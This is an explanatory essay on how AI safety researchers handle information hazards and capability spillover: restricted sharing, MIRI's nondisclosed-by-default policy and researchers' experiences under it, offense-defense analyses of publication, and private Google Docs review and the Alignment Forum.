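# Sharing sensitive AI safety research without publishing it

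## Why some safety research is shared but not published

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems reliable, under human control and hard to misuse. Researchers publish much of their work openly, as most computer scientists do. They share some of it only with chosen colleagues because they think wide circulation would do harm. The options between a private email and a public paper differ in who decides, who may read the work, what readers promise and how long the restriction lasts.

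Suppose a researcher at a small institute finds a new way of training language models, the systems behind chatbots. It makes models follow instructions more faithfully, as she intended, but it also has the unintended effect of letting them reach the same level of skill with two-thirds of the computing power. If she posts the method online, every safety team can use it, but so can every company trying to build more powerful AI. If she keeps it to herself, it helps nobody, and nobody can check it for mistakes. She could share it with just two friends, or with the safety teams at the big AI companies, though those companies would also want to use it to cut their training costs.

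### The vocabulary

The general term for her problem is *information hazard*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that can cause harm or help someone cause it. Many writers now use the word, or its short form *infohazard*, for the information itself. One example is the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea alone can also be hazardous, since a well-prepared team that hears of using fission for a bomb may be able to work out the rest. The training method is a hazard of this kind because a competent engineer could probably rebuild it from a one-paragraph description. Bostrom adds that clumsy secrecy attracts attention. If a researcher announces that she has found something too dangerous to publish, her rivals learn where to look for it.

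*Exfohazard* is a narrower word from the online forums where safety researchers talk. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) wanted to reserve "infohazard" for things a person would rather not hear, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. He settled on "exfohazard" for information that does the reader no harm but leaves everyone worse off if many people know it, such as the DNA sequence of smallpox. A commenter on *Publishing alignment research and exfohazards* explains it more briefly as information that nobody should leak. By Bostrom's definition, every exfohazard is also an information hazard, and someone replying to Yudkowsky objected that people in biodefence already used "infohazard" in its broad sense.

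*Capability spillover* is the help that safety research gives to people building more powerful AI, such as the cheaper training in the example. One real case that worried people was H3, a design for language models. According to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, some safety researchers saw H3 as an advance in capabilities that had come out of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The commenter did not think the case should change anyone's mind much. In a broader example from *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, long study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another, has led to many basic improvements in models. Much of that study was informal tinkering, so it is better evidence that understanding models helps improve them than that safety papers in particular speed up capabilities research.

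An *access tier* is a group of readers with rules on who may join and what they may do with what they read. The researcher might give her own team the code, give a dozen outside colleagues a written description on condition that they don't share it, and tell the public only that she has a result. If she checks the colleagues' identity, purpose or reputation first, they are *vetted readers*. A commenter on *Publishing alignment research and exfohazards* doubts that any vetting would stop a determined government, in which case the only outsiders to learn the secret would be the most capable and dangerous ones.

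The *unilateralist's curse* is a reason to expect too much release when each holder of a secret decides alone. Five colleagues have the training method, four of them think that posting it would do harm, and the fifth disagrees and posts it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, put this into a simple model. Each of $N$ people wants to act only if the true value of acting, $V^*$, is positive, but each sees only $V^*$ plus a random error. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors and $V^*$ is negative, the chance that at least one person wrongly goes ahead is

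$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

If a release has a true value of −1 and each person's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, a single person will wrongly judge the release beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and over 80% with ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone.

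The physicist Joseph Rotblat was once in this position. He saw in 1939 that uranium fission could produce an explosive chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind and told colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

Discussion among the holders would help, but it may also spread the secret. If they can't discuss it, each holder can require a higher estimated value before releasing the work. In one version of the model, with four holders, the best rule is to release only if the estimated value is at least one standard deviation above zero. The holders can also leave the choice to the group, a policy that a working version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The curse also works in reverse when any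 one member can block a release, because the lowest estimate then decides the outcome and useful work stays hidden. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, disputes the whole lesson and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not clearly support their remedy.

### Three reasons for holding work back

The most familiar reason for not publishing is that a criminal, a terrorist or a hostile state could read the work and become more dangerous. Bostrom calls this an enemy hazard. Checks on readers' identity and purpose help somewhat, because most honest researchers pass them and many attackers do not. The restriction can also be lifted if someone builds a defence.

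A separate worry is that publishing safety research could speed up AI development. Bostrom calls this a development hazard, meaning progress that leads to harm whether or not there is any enemy. In this case, the author wants to keep the work from skilled, law-abiding engineers at AI companies, who would pass any identity check and may work alongside the safety researchers the author most wants to reach. No patch removes the danger, so secrecy can only delay it. This worry, more than fear of attackers, led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, to keep its research private by default. The dispute over whether alignment research should be public at all is largely about how much it would speed up AI development.

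Commercial and reputational secrecy protects the holder, such as a company that does not want to lose its lead or look careless. Outsiders can seldom tell this motive from the other two, because a company that withheld the training method to protect its lead could still cite the dangers of a race. Bostrom, drawing on the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, points out that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so they have their own reasons to find publication dangerous. Fear of embarrassment can be a legitimate reason for privacy, though. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, which found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts stifled dissent in the meetings. Some drafts stay private only because researchers want friends to catch their mistakes first, which does little harm.

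### What publication provides

Sharing research only with a private circle has several disadvantages compared with publishing it, and the most important is probably weaker criticism. Friends share assumptions and forgive errors that strangers would look for. In the example, the safety benefit of the training method and its effect on the pace of AI are both one person's estimates. Until someone else repeats the work, which usually requires the code and data as well as a description, she may be withholding a result that is wrong.

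Open publication gives researchers the credit they need to get jobs and grants. Newcomers without contacts in the field, such as students in other countries, can learn it only from public work. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, warn that less openness could leave control over AI advances with a few wealthy research groups and nations. Open publication also gives the public some view of what laboratories are working on, which it needs to hold them to account.

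Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of information are so large.

### When openness helps defenders

In February 2019 the AI developer OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It released the model in stages over the following months and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program warns its maker first and the public later. OpenAI's critics also borrowed from that field. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 to show that an attacker could easily do the same.

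In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether AI researchers were right to borrow disclosure norms from computer security. They considered only whether publishing a result with harmful uses leads, on balance, to more misuse or less.

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from one another. If so, publishing it does little harm. They reject the common excuse that another research group will soon publish the same thing, and say a researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. They then ask whether attackers can use the research. That depends on the attackers' skill, on how much else they need, and on whether defensive knowledge also helps them attack, as when the design of a detector shows how to evade it. Shevlane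 and Dafoe place the people who gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the result but could not have found it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. An insight helps strong teams that had narrowly missed it, code helps weaker ones, and a trained model helps those who could not afford the training.

The same two questions apply to defenders, along with three more: how many people will work on a fix once they know of the problem, whether a good fix exists, and how hard the fix would be to spread. The researcher then weighs the two sides, giving more weight to cases where the possible harm is larger, and repeats this for each form of release she could use.

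Publishing software flaws generally helps defenders more than attackers. A patch often takes only weeks, closes the hole completely and reaches users by automatic update, and attackers could often have found the flaw on their own. Publication is riskier in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to stop using master keys. Publishing a centrifuge design helps a country build a nuclear bomb but doesn't help anyone protect against one.

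On this account, AI is more like the locks, because its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, for example, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognizing one another by voice. Detection is a partial answer at best. Researchers who built Grover, a fake-news generator, found that once a detector had filtered its articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch. A detector for cloned voices might have to listen to everyone's calls. The most likely defenders, companies such as Facebook, employed many AI researchers and might well have found the insight on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

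That judgement dates from early 2020 and concerns fake text and cloned voices. It depends on things that change, such as who could rediscover a result and how well detectors work. It also leaves out the other benefits of openness, which the authors say might outweigh a loss of security. The framework is mainly about people who mean harm, whereas the researcher with the training method is worried about people who do not. An appendix suggests how to extend the framework to careless users. If hurried AI developers take the attackers' place, the Goldilocks zone contains the companies that have the computing power to use her method but have not thought of it. If most of them would find it within months anyway, keeping it secret achieves little.

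### Early proposals and a survey

The idea of a middle way between publishing research and withholding it is slightly older than the argument over GPT-2. In 2018 researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and several other organisations published a report on malicious uses of AI. They suggested sharing some results only among a predetermined set of people and organisations that met criteria such as good information security and adherence to ethical norms. Their example was AI for attacking computer systems, which trusted organisations could use to look for vulnerabilities. They also imagined institutions that would hold back a paper until safeguards were ready while preserving its authors' credit for being first. They offered these ideas as topics for study, and warned that companies should not use the risk of misuse as an excuse to protect their competitive position.

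Whittlestone and Ovadya tried to break the argument into questions that people could settle separately. They ask what forms release can take, when each is right, what process should govern the choice, who should take part in that process, and who should manage and fund it. They divide the form of release into content, timing and distribution. The GPT-2 dispute was mostly about content and timing, whereas private sharing concerns distribution. They also trace much of the disagreement to different factual beliefs about how bad misuse would be compared with concentrated power, whether holding work back achieves anything if others will release it anyway, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expects such systems soon has reason to set up a process before it is much needed.

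Working researchers were more open to restraint than the dispute over GPT-2 might suggest. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote to 3,030 people with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). One question was whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", defined as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing any work with some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour and be able to change a real decision, such as whether to leave parts out.

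| Should institutions practise pre-publication review? | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 20% |
| Somewhat agree | 39% |
| Somewhat disagree | 19% |
| Strongly disagree | 14% |
| Don't know | 6% |

The 59% in favour were supporting something fairly modest, an hour's serious conversation with no outsider present. Academics were also more likely than others to reply. Of those who saw the question about what to share, 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, and only 22% said the same of the trained model. Requiring the description but not the model suits a case like GPT-2, where the worry was the model itself. It doesn't help with the training method, where the high-level description is the dangerous part.

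## MIRI's policy of keeping research private by default

In November 2018, MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares (2018), its executive director, explained the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, which he wrote with other staff. Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety.

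Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they believed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. MIRI made keeping research private its default in 2018, but it had been cautious about publishing before then. For example, staff checked logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, for possible dangers before releasing it, although it involved almost no engineering.

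The rule mainly protected projects that MIRI had begun in 2017. Developers make most modern AI by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers inside a program to improve its output. The program may work very well without anyone understanding how. MIRI hoped to find a different foundation that people could understand and direct from the start. Soares measured progress by "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but doesn't confuse a good student today.

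### Soares's reasons

Soares thought that outsiders would get little from MIRI's unfinished ideas. He compared them to the hundreds of pages of laboratory notes in which Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed those discoveries into a few equations, and most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. The comparison works only if somebody at MIRI eventually condenses its ideas in a similar way. It is also a better argument against spending months on papers than against sending rough notes to an interested colleague elsewhere. There were a few such colleagues, and Soares called the lost collaboration with them a real drawback.

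Soares also wanted to save time, because he expected advanced AI to cause a catastrophe unless someone solved alignment first, and explaining the work to a wide audience took time away from doing it. Startup founders had reported that working in secret helped them concentrate, though he gave this less weight. Skipping the explanations makes sense if outside criticism is mostly useless, and Soares found that people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood their purpose. But if the whole approach rested on a mistake, explaining it to outsiders might have been the quickest way to find out.

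The third reason was capability spillover, which Soares explained with two analogies. Interval arithmetic gives an upper and a lower bound for each answer, which makes results more trustworthy without making computers any faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, he wanted to spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but the people who developed machine learning depended on it. Insights of that kind might help others build powerful AI years later, in ways nobody at MIRI had foreseen. Since he couldn't tell in advance which kind he had, he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

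The spillover argument holds only if the research succeeds, its ideas matter to mainstream AI, and other people have time to develop them. Soares accepted the last condition. If existing methods were already close to human-level AI, MIRI's ideas would arrive too late to speed anything up. So the further off advanced AI is, the stronger the spillover argument becomes and the weaker the argument from haste. MIRI's staff disagreed about the date, and people who are unsure can reasonably give some weight to both arguments. But Soares offered no test for when an idea had become safe, so the restriction has no obvious end.

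MIRI's most distinctive argument was that secrecy helps researchers think. Soares said that he and his colleagues flinched away from ideas whose effect on AI capabilities they had not yet worked out, which was usually the case because working it out took a lot of effort. Looking only for ideas that were safe to share with everyone ruled out a large number that were only *probably* safe, and perhaps most of the deep insights with them. MIRI had tried "closed" rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing said would leave the room any time soon, and researchers reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions there. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only when someone wanted to publish it.

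It seems psychologically plausible that privacy helps researchers brainstorm freely, but the evidence is the researchers' own impressions. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) noted that small research retreats seemed to produce unusually good conversations, and put much of this down to their novelty and short duration. Retreats also differ from office life in other ways. The argument does not require much secrecy either. A rule that nothing said in a discussion is shared outside it without the speakers' consent would be enough, even at an institute that normally publishes.

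Keeping research private preserved MIRI's options. MIRI could not take back a published paper, but it could later share a private finding with the public, with other private safety groups, or only with organisations that had good security and a commitment to the common good. Soares acknowledged that waiting also closes some options, because others have less time to build on the work and may waste effort rediscovering it.

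He listed five drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, help outside researchers less, get less feedback, find it harder to raise money, and have the trouble of keeping secrets. He planned to make up for some of the lost recruiting and was not very worried about outsiders' progress. He wrote that MIRI would probably feel the other three in full. MIRI could accept the drawbacks in 2018 because it had more money than before and had decided to leave persuading the wider field to others.

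### Who could release work

Soares did not describe a release committee or a timetable, but he said people in the closed rooms expected an idea to get out only after a tedious bureaucratic process and with everyone's active support. A MIRI staff member later gave a gentler account, saying that a project should be made public, with no bureaucracy, if all the researchers on it thought it obviously should be. The default was for people who felt uneasy about publishing and wanted to put off the decision without having to justify themselves. The staff member thought they needed this help because machine learning researchers have strong incentives to publish and easily persuade themselves that their work is safe.

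On either account, one doubtful colleague was enough to stop a quick release, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If a release has a true value of +1 and the researchers' errors are as in the earlier example, requiring unanimity would block it about half the time with four researchers and over 80% of the time with ten. MIRI's staff could talk to one another, which should reduce these errors, but the policy still strongly favoured keeping research private.

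Some people at MIRI worked outside this policy, including Evan Hubinger, who joined after an internship at OpenAI. He and MIRI agreed that his research would stay public by default, because he was studying how to align AI systems built with ordinary machine learning and thought this required working with the whole field. He still intended to check each result for possible harm. In 2020 he published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Other MIRI researchers also published that year, and their work included a new mathematical framework for thinking about agents and their surroundings. MIRI warned, however, that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

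In response to Hubinger's announcement, another forum member advised friends not to accept secrets lightly. People who hold secrets have to keep checking what they may say in public and cannot give the true reasons for their beliefs. Many stop taking part in public discussion because it is too much trouble.

### Reactions in 2018 and what followed

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent AI research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences. OpenAI had written in its charter that year that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons. In his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark went through the costs Soares had listed and added that many AI researchers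 were privately wondering when to withhold work. He also pointed out that MIRI could afford to plan for the long term because people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency had given it millions of dollars in 2017.

At the end of 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's annual update in December 2020, Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to new experiments.

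It is hard to say how much secrecy contributed to the project's failure. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Outside critics are good at finding such flaws, so the policy may have deprived MIRI of an early warning. But the project was a long shot from the beginning, and most long shots fail even when the research is public. It is also unclear from the failure whether the ideas were dangerous. An approach that never worked as an alternative to gradient descent probably would not have helped AI companies much, though a fragment of it might have.

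In MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, put policy and communication ahead of research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had found politicians and the public more willing to listen than it expected. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and meant to explain its view of the danger candidly to a broad audience. This removed one of the reasons for keeping research private, because in 2018 MIRI had been able to accept the drawbacks of silence partly by leaving persuasion to others. It still planned some technical research, but Bourgon wrote that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed.

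One employee was blunter in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025). Speaking personally, the employee called an ambitious research push "absolutely the right bet" but said it had resulted in essentially nothing. The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, but probably meant the project that Soares had given up on, or its last stage.

### Working under secrecy

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before the public announcement. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) wrote that MIRI became very secretive once its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Many of her colleagues had secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She and others were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, in case the question forced someone to reveal that they had a secret project. They were supposed to describe their work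 to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. People also discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, saying that an honest public conversation about it could make AI come sooner.

If her account is right, these rules undid much of what Soares hoped to gain. He wanted researchers to share ideas with one another first and worry about the dangers later, but researchers who aren't allowed to ask what a colleague is doing have to worry about the dangers from the start.

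One reader thought it absurd to keep secrets from the people who best understood the danger. Another replied that armies and intelligence services routinely tell even trusted staff only what they need to know, to limit how much any one person can reveal by mistake. Taylor answered that the rule against asking hid only *who* had a secret project, which would be almost worthless to a rival. Researchers could have said that they had one and declined to describe it. Taylor's argument is stronger, since the rule prevented a good deal of ordinary conversation among researchers and protected very little.

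Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt misunderstood in places. His main example was a plan for using advanced AI safely. He had proposed it as his best current idea, but she had described it as something that had to happen. He did not dispute her description of the secrecy rules.

Taylor also linked the atmosphere at MIRI to a severe mental health crisis she had in late 2017. She wrote that after a year among people who took seriously the possibility that a blog post could help destroy the world, she came to believe that her own thoughts could do so. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected that she had left out a more important cause, the influence of a social circle outside MIRI, though he said he lacked hard evidence for all of his points. Many readers found him convincing. Her reply, *Occupational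 Infohazards* (2021), records that her post's score on the forum fell from above 200 to 61, while his comment reached 382. The votes do not settle what made her ill, and Alexander's objection does not address her account of the research rules.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a conversation about a team of junior researchers whom Soares loosely mentored from September 2022. Kwa, a member of the team, said that it had a single "info bubble". Ideas that came from Soares could not leave the bubble without his approval, while members could share their own ideas as they saw fit. In practice they struggled to tell the two apart, because the project's purpose was to absorb Soares's way of thinking and almost everything they came up with owed something to him. Before sharing an idea, they would have needed a long conversation about where each part of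 it had come from, so they tended to share nothing.

Soares also withheld most of his detailed ideas from the team. He judged that good researchers could manage without them, and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. Kwa thought everyone had been too cautious, and that the team didn't have enough evidence for the theory that Soares's way of thinking would spread through other safety researchers to OpenAI and speed up its work. When the members finally discussed their research with Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher, he pointed out problems that would have made Kwa leave earlier, had Kwa known about them. The main one was that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to make easy discoveries likely.

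Kwa's story is the best evidence here that secrecy deprived MIRI of useful criticism, because he can name the conversation that would have changed his decision. He also blamed the team's inexperience, a lack of concrete problems and difficulty communicating with Soares, among other things, and he was not certain that fuller access to Soares's ideas would have saved the project. Soares disputed one detail. He said that under the agreement he had made, the members owed confidentiality to Vivek Hebbar, a researcher on the team, who would judge what could be shared. Soares had tried to tell them this, perhaps without success. If he is right, the team was following a stricter rule than it had agreed to, which can easily happen when the terms of a secret are vague and asking about them is awkward.

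Kwa suggested that a group publish by default until it starts to get impressive results, then go private. He doubted that a breakthrough would come all at once, so there should be time to switch. In 2018, MIRI feared ideas whose importance nobody recognises for years, and Kwa's rule would not keep those private.

### Paying for research that donors cannot read

One forum writer, who compared AI safety organisations every year for potential donors, found almost nothing from MIRI to assess for 2018. The reviewer argued that funding secret work on trust invites charlatans, but refusing to fund it pushes honest researchers to publish dangerous ideas to get money. The reviewer thought MIRI might be silent because its work was important and hazardous, but it might equally have failed to produce anything worth publishing, or be enjoying the feeling of having exciting secrets.

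The reviewer considered some ways donors could deal with the secrecy. Donors could rely on the researchers' honesty, or hope that employees would expose wrongdoing without leaking the research. More promisingly, a few large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. The reviewer did not know of any such arrangement at MIRI.

A supporter of MIRI answered that publication had never provided much of a check. Academics and companies had ignored its papers when they were public, and the few outsiders who engaged with them mostly said they did not see how the approach would work. This supporter gave money because MIRI's leaders seemed to think clearly about the problem, and secrecy had not changed that. The point about the past is fair, but a donor who trusts the leaders' judgement is poorly placed to notice when that judgement goes wrong. Even this supporter wanted MIRI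 to publish a few clear results and an honest report each year.

The reviewer gave such reports little weight because some organisations are better at selling themselves than others. This concern applies less to bad news. When Soares said the project had largely failed, donors had good reason to believe him, since he had nothing to gain by saying so. But they still could not tell whether the problem had been visible a year earlier.

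Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, continued to support MIRI under the policy. Its partner foundation, Good Ventures, lists a recommended grant of $2,652,500 over two years, dated February 2019, three months after the announcement. Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750 in 2020. MIRI reported that $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million it had received that year, about two-thirds, came from Open Philanthropy.

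Open Philanthropy set the size of both grants by combining the judgements of committee members. It considered the case for and against MIRI much the same as in earlier years, when it had public research to assess. According to forum members, it had thought poorly of MIRI's work until the logical induction paper changed its mind. It did not say in its 2020 announcement whether anyone on the committee had read the private research. A smaller donor who followed its lead was therefore relying on a committee's opinion of MIRI, which may have been based largely on work from before the policy.

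## Invited Google Docs and the Alignment Forum

Many AI safety researchers who want private feedback on their work write a draft in Google Docs and send a link to people they trust, who leave comments in the margin and can read one another's. This is simpler than MIRI's approach of announcing a policy and writing down its reasons. Nobody signs an agreement, and usually only good manners stop a reader from passing the text on. The author may or may not publish the finished piece later.

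A regular contributor to the online forum LessWrong noticed that these drafts often had about ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum, a more selective site run by the same team. Some of the comments came from people who almost never wrote in public. Some only corrected typos, but many were substantial. Authors left comments they disagreed with or had no room for out of the finished piece, so the public never saw many of the arguments.

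The tenfold figure is one person's impression, and it probably overstates the advantage of private drafts, since authors invite the people most likely to respond. But nobody who replied to the contributor disputed the pattern, and they offered many explanations for it.

### Why people comment in private

The most obvious explanation was privacy. Someone who represents an organisation, or who knows something partly secret, can't speak freely on a public site. A member of the LessWrong team thought that secrecy usually mattered less than being free to be wrong. In public, a careless remark attracts critics who miss its point or want to embarrass its author. The author then has to argue about a side issue or appear to be dodging a fair question, sometimes one they have already answered many times.

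Another commenter said that polishing a public comment took three to five times as long as writing a rough one, and the extra time often stopped them from commenting. When they described one way an advanced AI might behave, people who knew them wouldn't conclude that they had strangely confident views about the future, but in public they felt obliged to qualify every such remark.

Others credited Google Docs itself, which attaches each comment to the line it concerns and lets readers suggest wording that the author can accept immediately, so a second draft takes shape during the discussion. A blogger has to gather the comments and find the energy to revise a post that already felt finished. Some people also said that an invitation made them feel the author wanted their opinion in particular, and that readers took criticism in a shared draft as help when they might have taken the same words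 under a public post as an attack.

One user left detailed editing marks on public LessWrong posts, as one would in a shared draft, and the writers did not welcome them. The LessWrong team member thought this was because the writers had never asked for an editor. If so, software is probably not the main reason the discussion happens in Google Docs, and better commenting tools on a public site would not be enough to move it there.

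Some people find private drafts stressful too. The contributor who had raised the subject found them *more* stressful than public threads, fearing that one foolish comment would end the invitations. The contributor also felt pressure to make a good first impression on strangers who never wrote anywhere else. The LessWrong team member had not expected this and called it a significant update. A second researcher had felt the same, though not strongly. The ease that others described seems to come from already knowing the other readers, which does not help someone new to the field.

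### Drafting in private and publishing later

The fullest defence of the practice came from a commenter who followed it. The commenter argued that authors usually know who can improve a piece, and that asking everyone lowers the average quality of the feedback. Authors who send someone a draft also implicitly promise to take that person's criticism seriously, which they don't owe to every stranger who replies to a post. They can also make embarrassing mistakes without leaving them permanently on the public record.

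This commenter thought the arrangement was good for the field as well as for authors. A small group removes errors while the stakes are low, and the author then puts their reputation behind the published version. Outsiders can attack that version if the group shared a blind spot, so the commenter wanted public debate to tolerate a good deal of conflict.

Much of academic life works this way, and the defence is convincing for drafts that are later published, but it doesn't cover those that never appear. Even when a piece is published, outsiders cannot see which objections the first readers raised or how the author answered them, so they may spend time repeating the private discussion.

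The commenter was not very worried about the lost comments, because readers could rework their private remarks into public ones. The LessWrong team member replied that people don't do this in practice, and that reminding them now and then would not change their incentives. By the time a piece comes out, its early readers have already told the author what they think and have little to gain from saying it again.

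The commenter took the exclusion of newcomers more seriously and called it the biggest risk in the system. The commenter suggested that established researchers look for good public comments by people they didn't know and send those people their next draft. The reply was again that people could do this but generally don't. Neither side had figures, but the reply is probably right, because the suggestion requires busy people to do unrewarded work for strangers.

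The LessWrong team wanted to keep the private stage and save more of what it produced. Ideally, an author could publish a draft and all its comments with one click. The team was looking at ways to make its own posts work more like Google Docs but could not promise anything soon. Publishing the comments would also require the commenters' consent, and people who knew that an author might later publish their remarks would presumably start polishing them again.

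### What people outside the circle missed

The contributor who started the discussion was well known on the forum, but got access to a couple of important drafts only after hearing about them by accident and asking for an invitation. Those drafts were still unpublished at the time. A student with no contacts in the field would not have known they existed.

Later, the same contributor gained access to a small sample of private documents about AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage AI. All of them seemed to be based on the assumption that a reasonable investment in research could produce an AI that was both safe and able to compete with less careful rivals. If that is true, the main danger is a race to the bottom, in which developers skimp on safety to get ahead, and the solution is to make sure everyone spends enough on it. But by then technical researchers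 were suggesting that no feasible amount of research might be enough. In that case, the world would at some point need to stop, limit or slow the development of AI, which is much harder to agree on.

One person familiar with governance researchers confirmed this impression of those who had little to do with technical work. Another, whose views lay about midway between the two groups, thought the governance researchers might not simply be uninformed. This person put the chance of transformative general AI within 20 years at about 10%, and the chance of extreme global cooperation at about 5%. Given those odds, it made sense for a good share of researchers to work on more modest agreements, which were more likely to succeed and would build their credibility. The private documents may have reflected such a choice, but outsiders had no way to tell.

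Technical researchers could have addressed this by telling their governance colleagues how pessimistic they were, but the contributor doubted that this would be simple, because the researchers kept their pessimism private too. One acquaintance had left a safety organisation partly because its approach had come to seem hopeless. Another had privately admitted to having little idea how their own research would ever contribute to a safe AI, and as far as the contributor knew had never written so in public. Someone replied that their own impression was very different, but didn't pursue the point because the two of them could not settle it without discussing particular people. The contributor wanted a private forum where researchers could voice such doubts frankly. Other people had similar plans for a platform with chosen readers.

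### Unpublished documents as authorities

A different danger is that a secret document can influence people who have never read it and so cannot find its mistakes. A critic inside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and funds much AI safety work, wrote that members trusted that secret Google Docs circulating among the movement's leaders contained the justification for its priorities. Members also trusted the leaders' judgement that some of this information was too hazardous to share.

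One reader questioned whether anyone really thought this way. The reader said people joked that an argument might be in one of those secret documents, but that joking about it was not the same as trusting it. A researcher replied that they had heard a fair number of comments suggesting trust, mostly about very long documents on AI safety and strategy that supposedly existed inside MIRI and OpenAI. The first reader agreed that people relied too much on MIRI's unseen reasoning, but had noticed nothing similar with OpenAI.

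The researcher did not object to all private documents. In the researcher's view, some contained real hazards, although people worried about this far too much outside biology, and others were not worth the time needed to make them publishable. A few were eventually published, such as Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which began as a collection of Google Docs. The researcher also admitted to giving a little more weight to a forecast of when advanced AI would arrive after hearing that its author had written 200 pages about it. That is reasonable up to a point, since length is evidence of effort, but a long document can rest on a bad assumption as easily as a short one.

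The researcher's best guess was that the existing system was significantly worse than it could be, and that its biggest fault was being hard for outsiders to judge. People with friends in the movement could at least decide whether to trust the authors, but sceptical outsiders had no way to do so and would give the hidden work less weight. The researcher thought they would largely be right to. This is a particular problem for a field that hopes to persuade governments.

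### The Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum opened in 2018, when the LessWrong team announced it as a "semi-private" place for technical discussion. It replaced an older site devoted mainly to a single line of research, and was meant to bring together people from organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It started with 50 to 100 members.

The word "semi-private" is slightly misleading, because anyone can read the whole Alignment Forum. Only members can post or comment on it directly. Everything they write also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply, and members and moderators can promote good posts and replies from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. These rules reduce noise but don't keep anything secret, so the forum would not help the researcher with the hazardous training method, and it would do little to reassure someone who is afraid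 of being wrong in public.

According to the launch announcement, anything a researcher would mention to a colleague in the same laboratory was welcome. The team surveyed the people it had invited to the trial version, and the 34 who replied expected to write a combined total of about one post and three comments a day. At three comments per post, a private draft would need only about 30 remarks in the margin to reach the contributor's tenfold figure, which makes that figure easier to believe.

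Some LessWrong users disliked the new arrangement from the start. One complained that special symbols beside members' names and votes made everyone else's lower status explicit.

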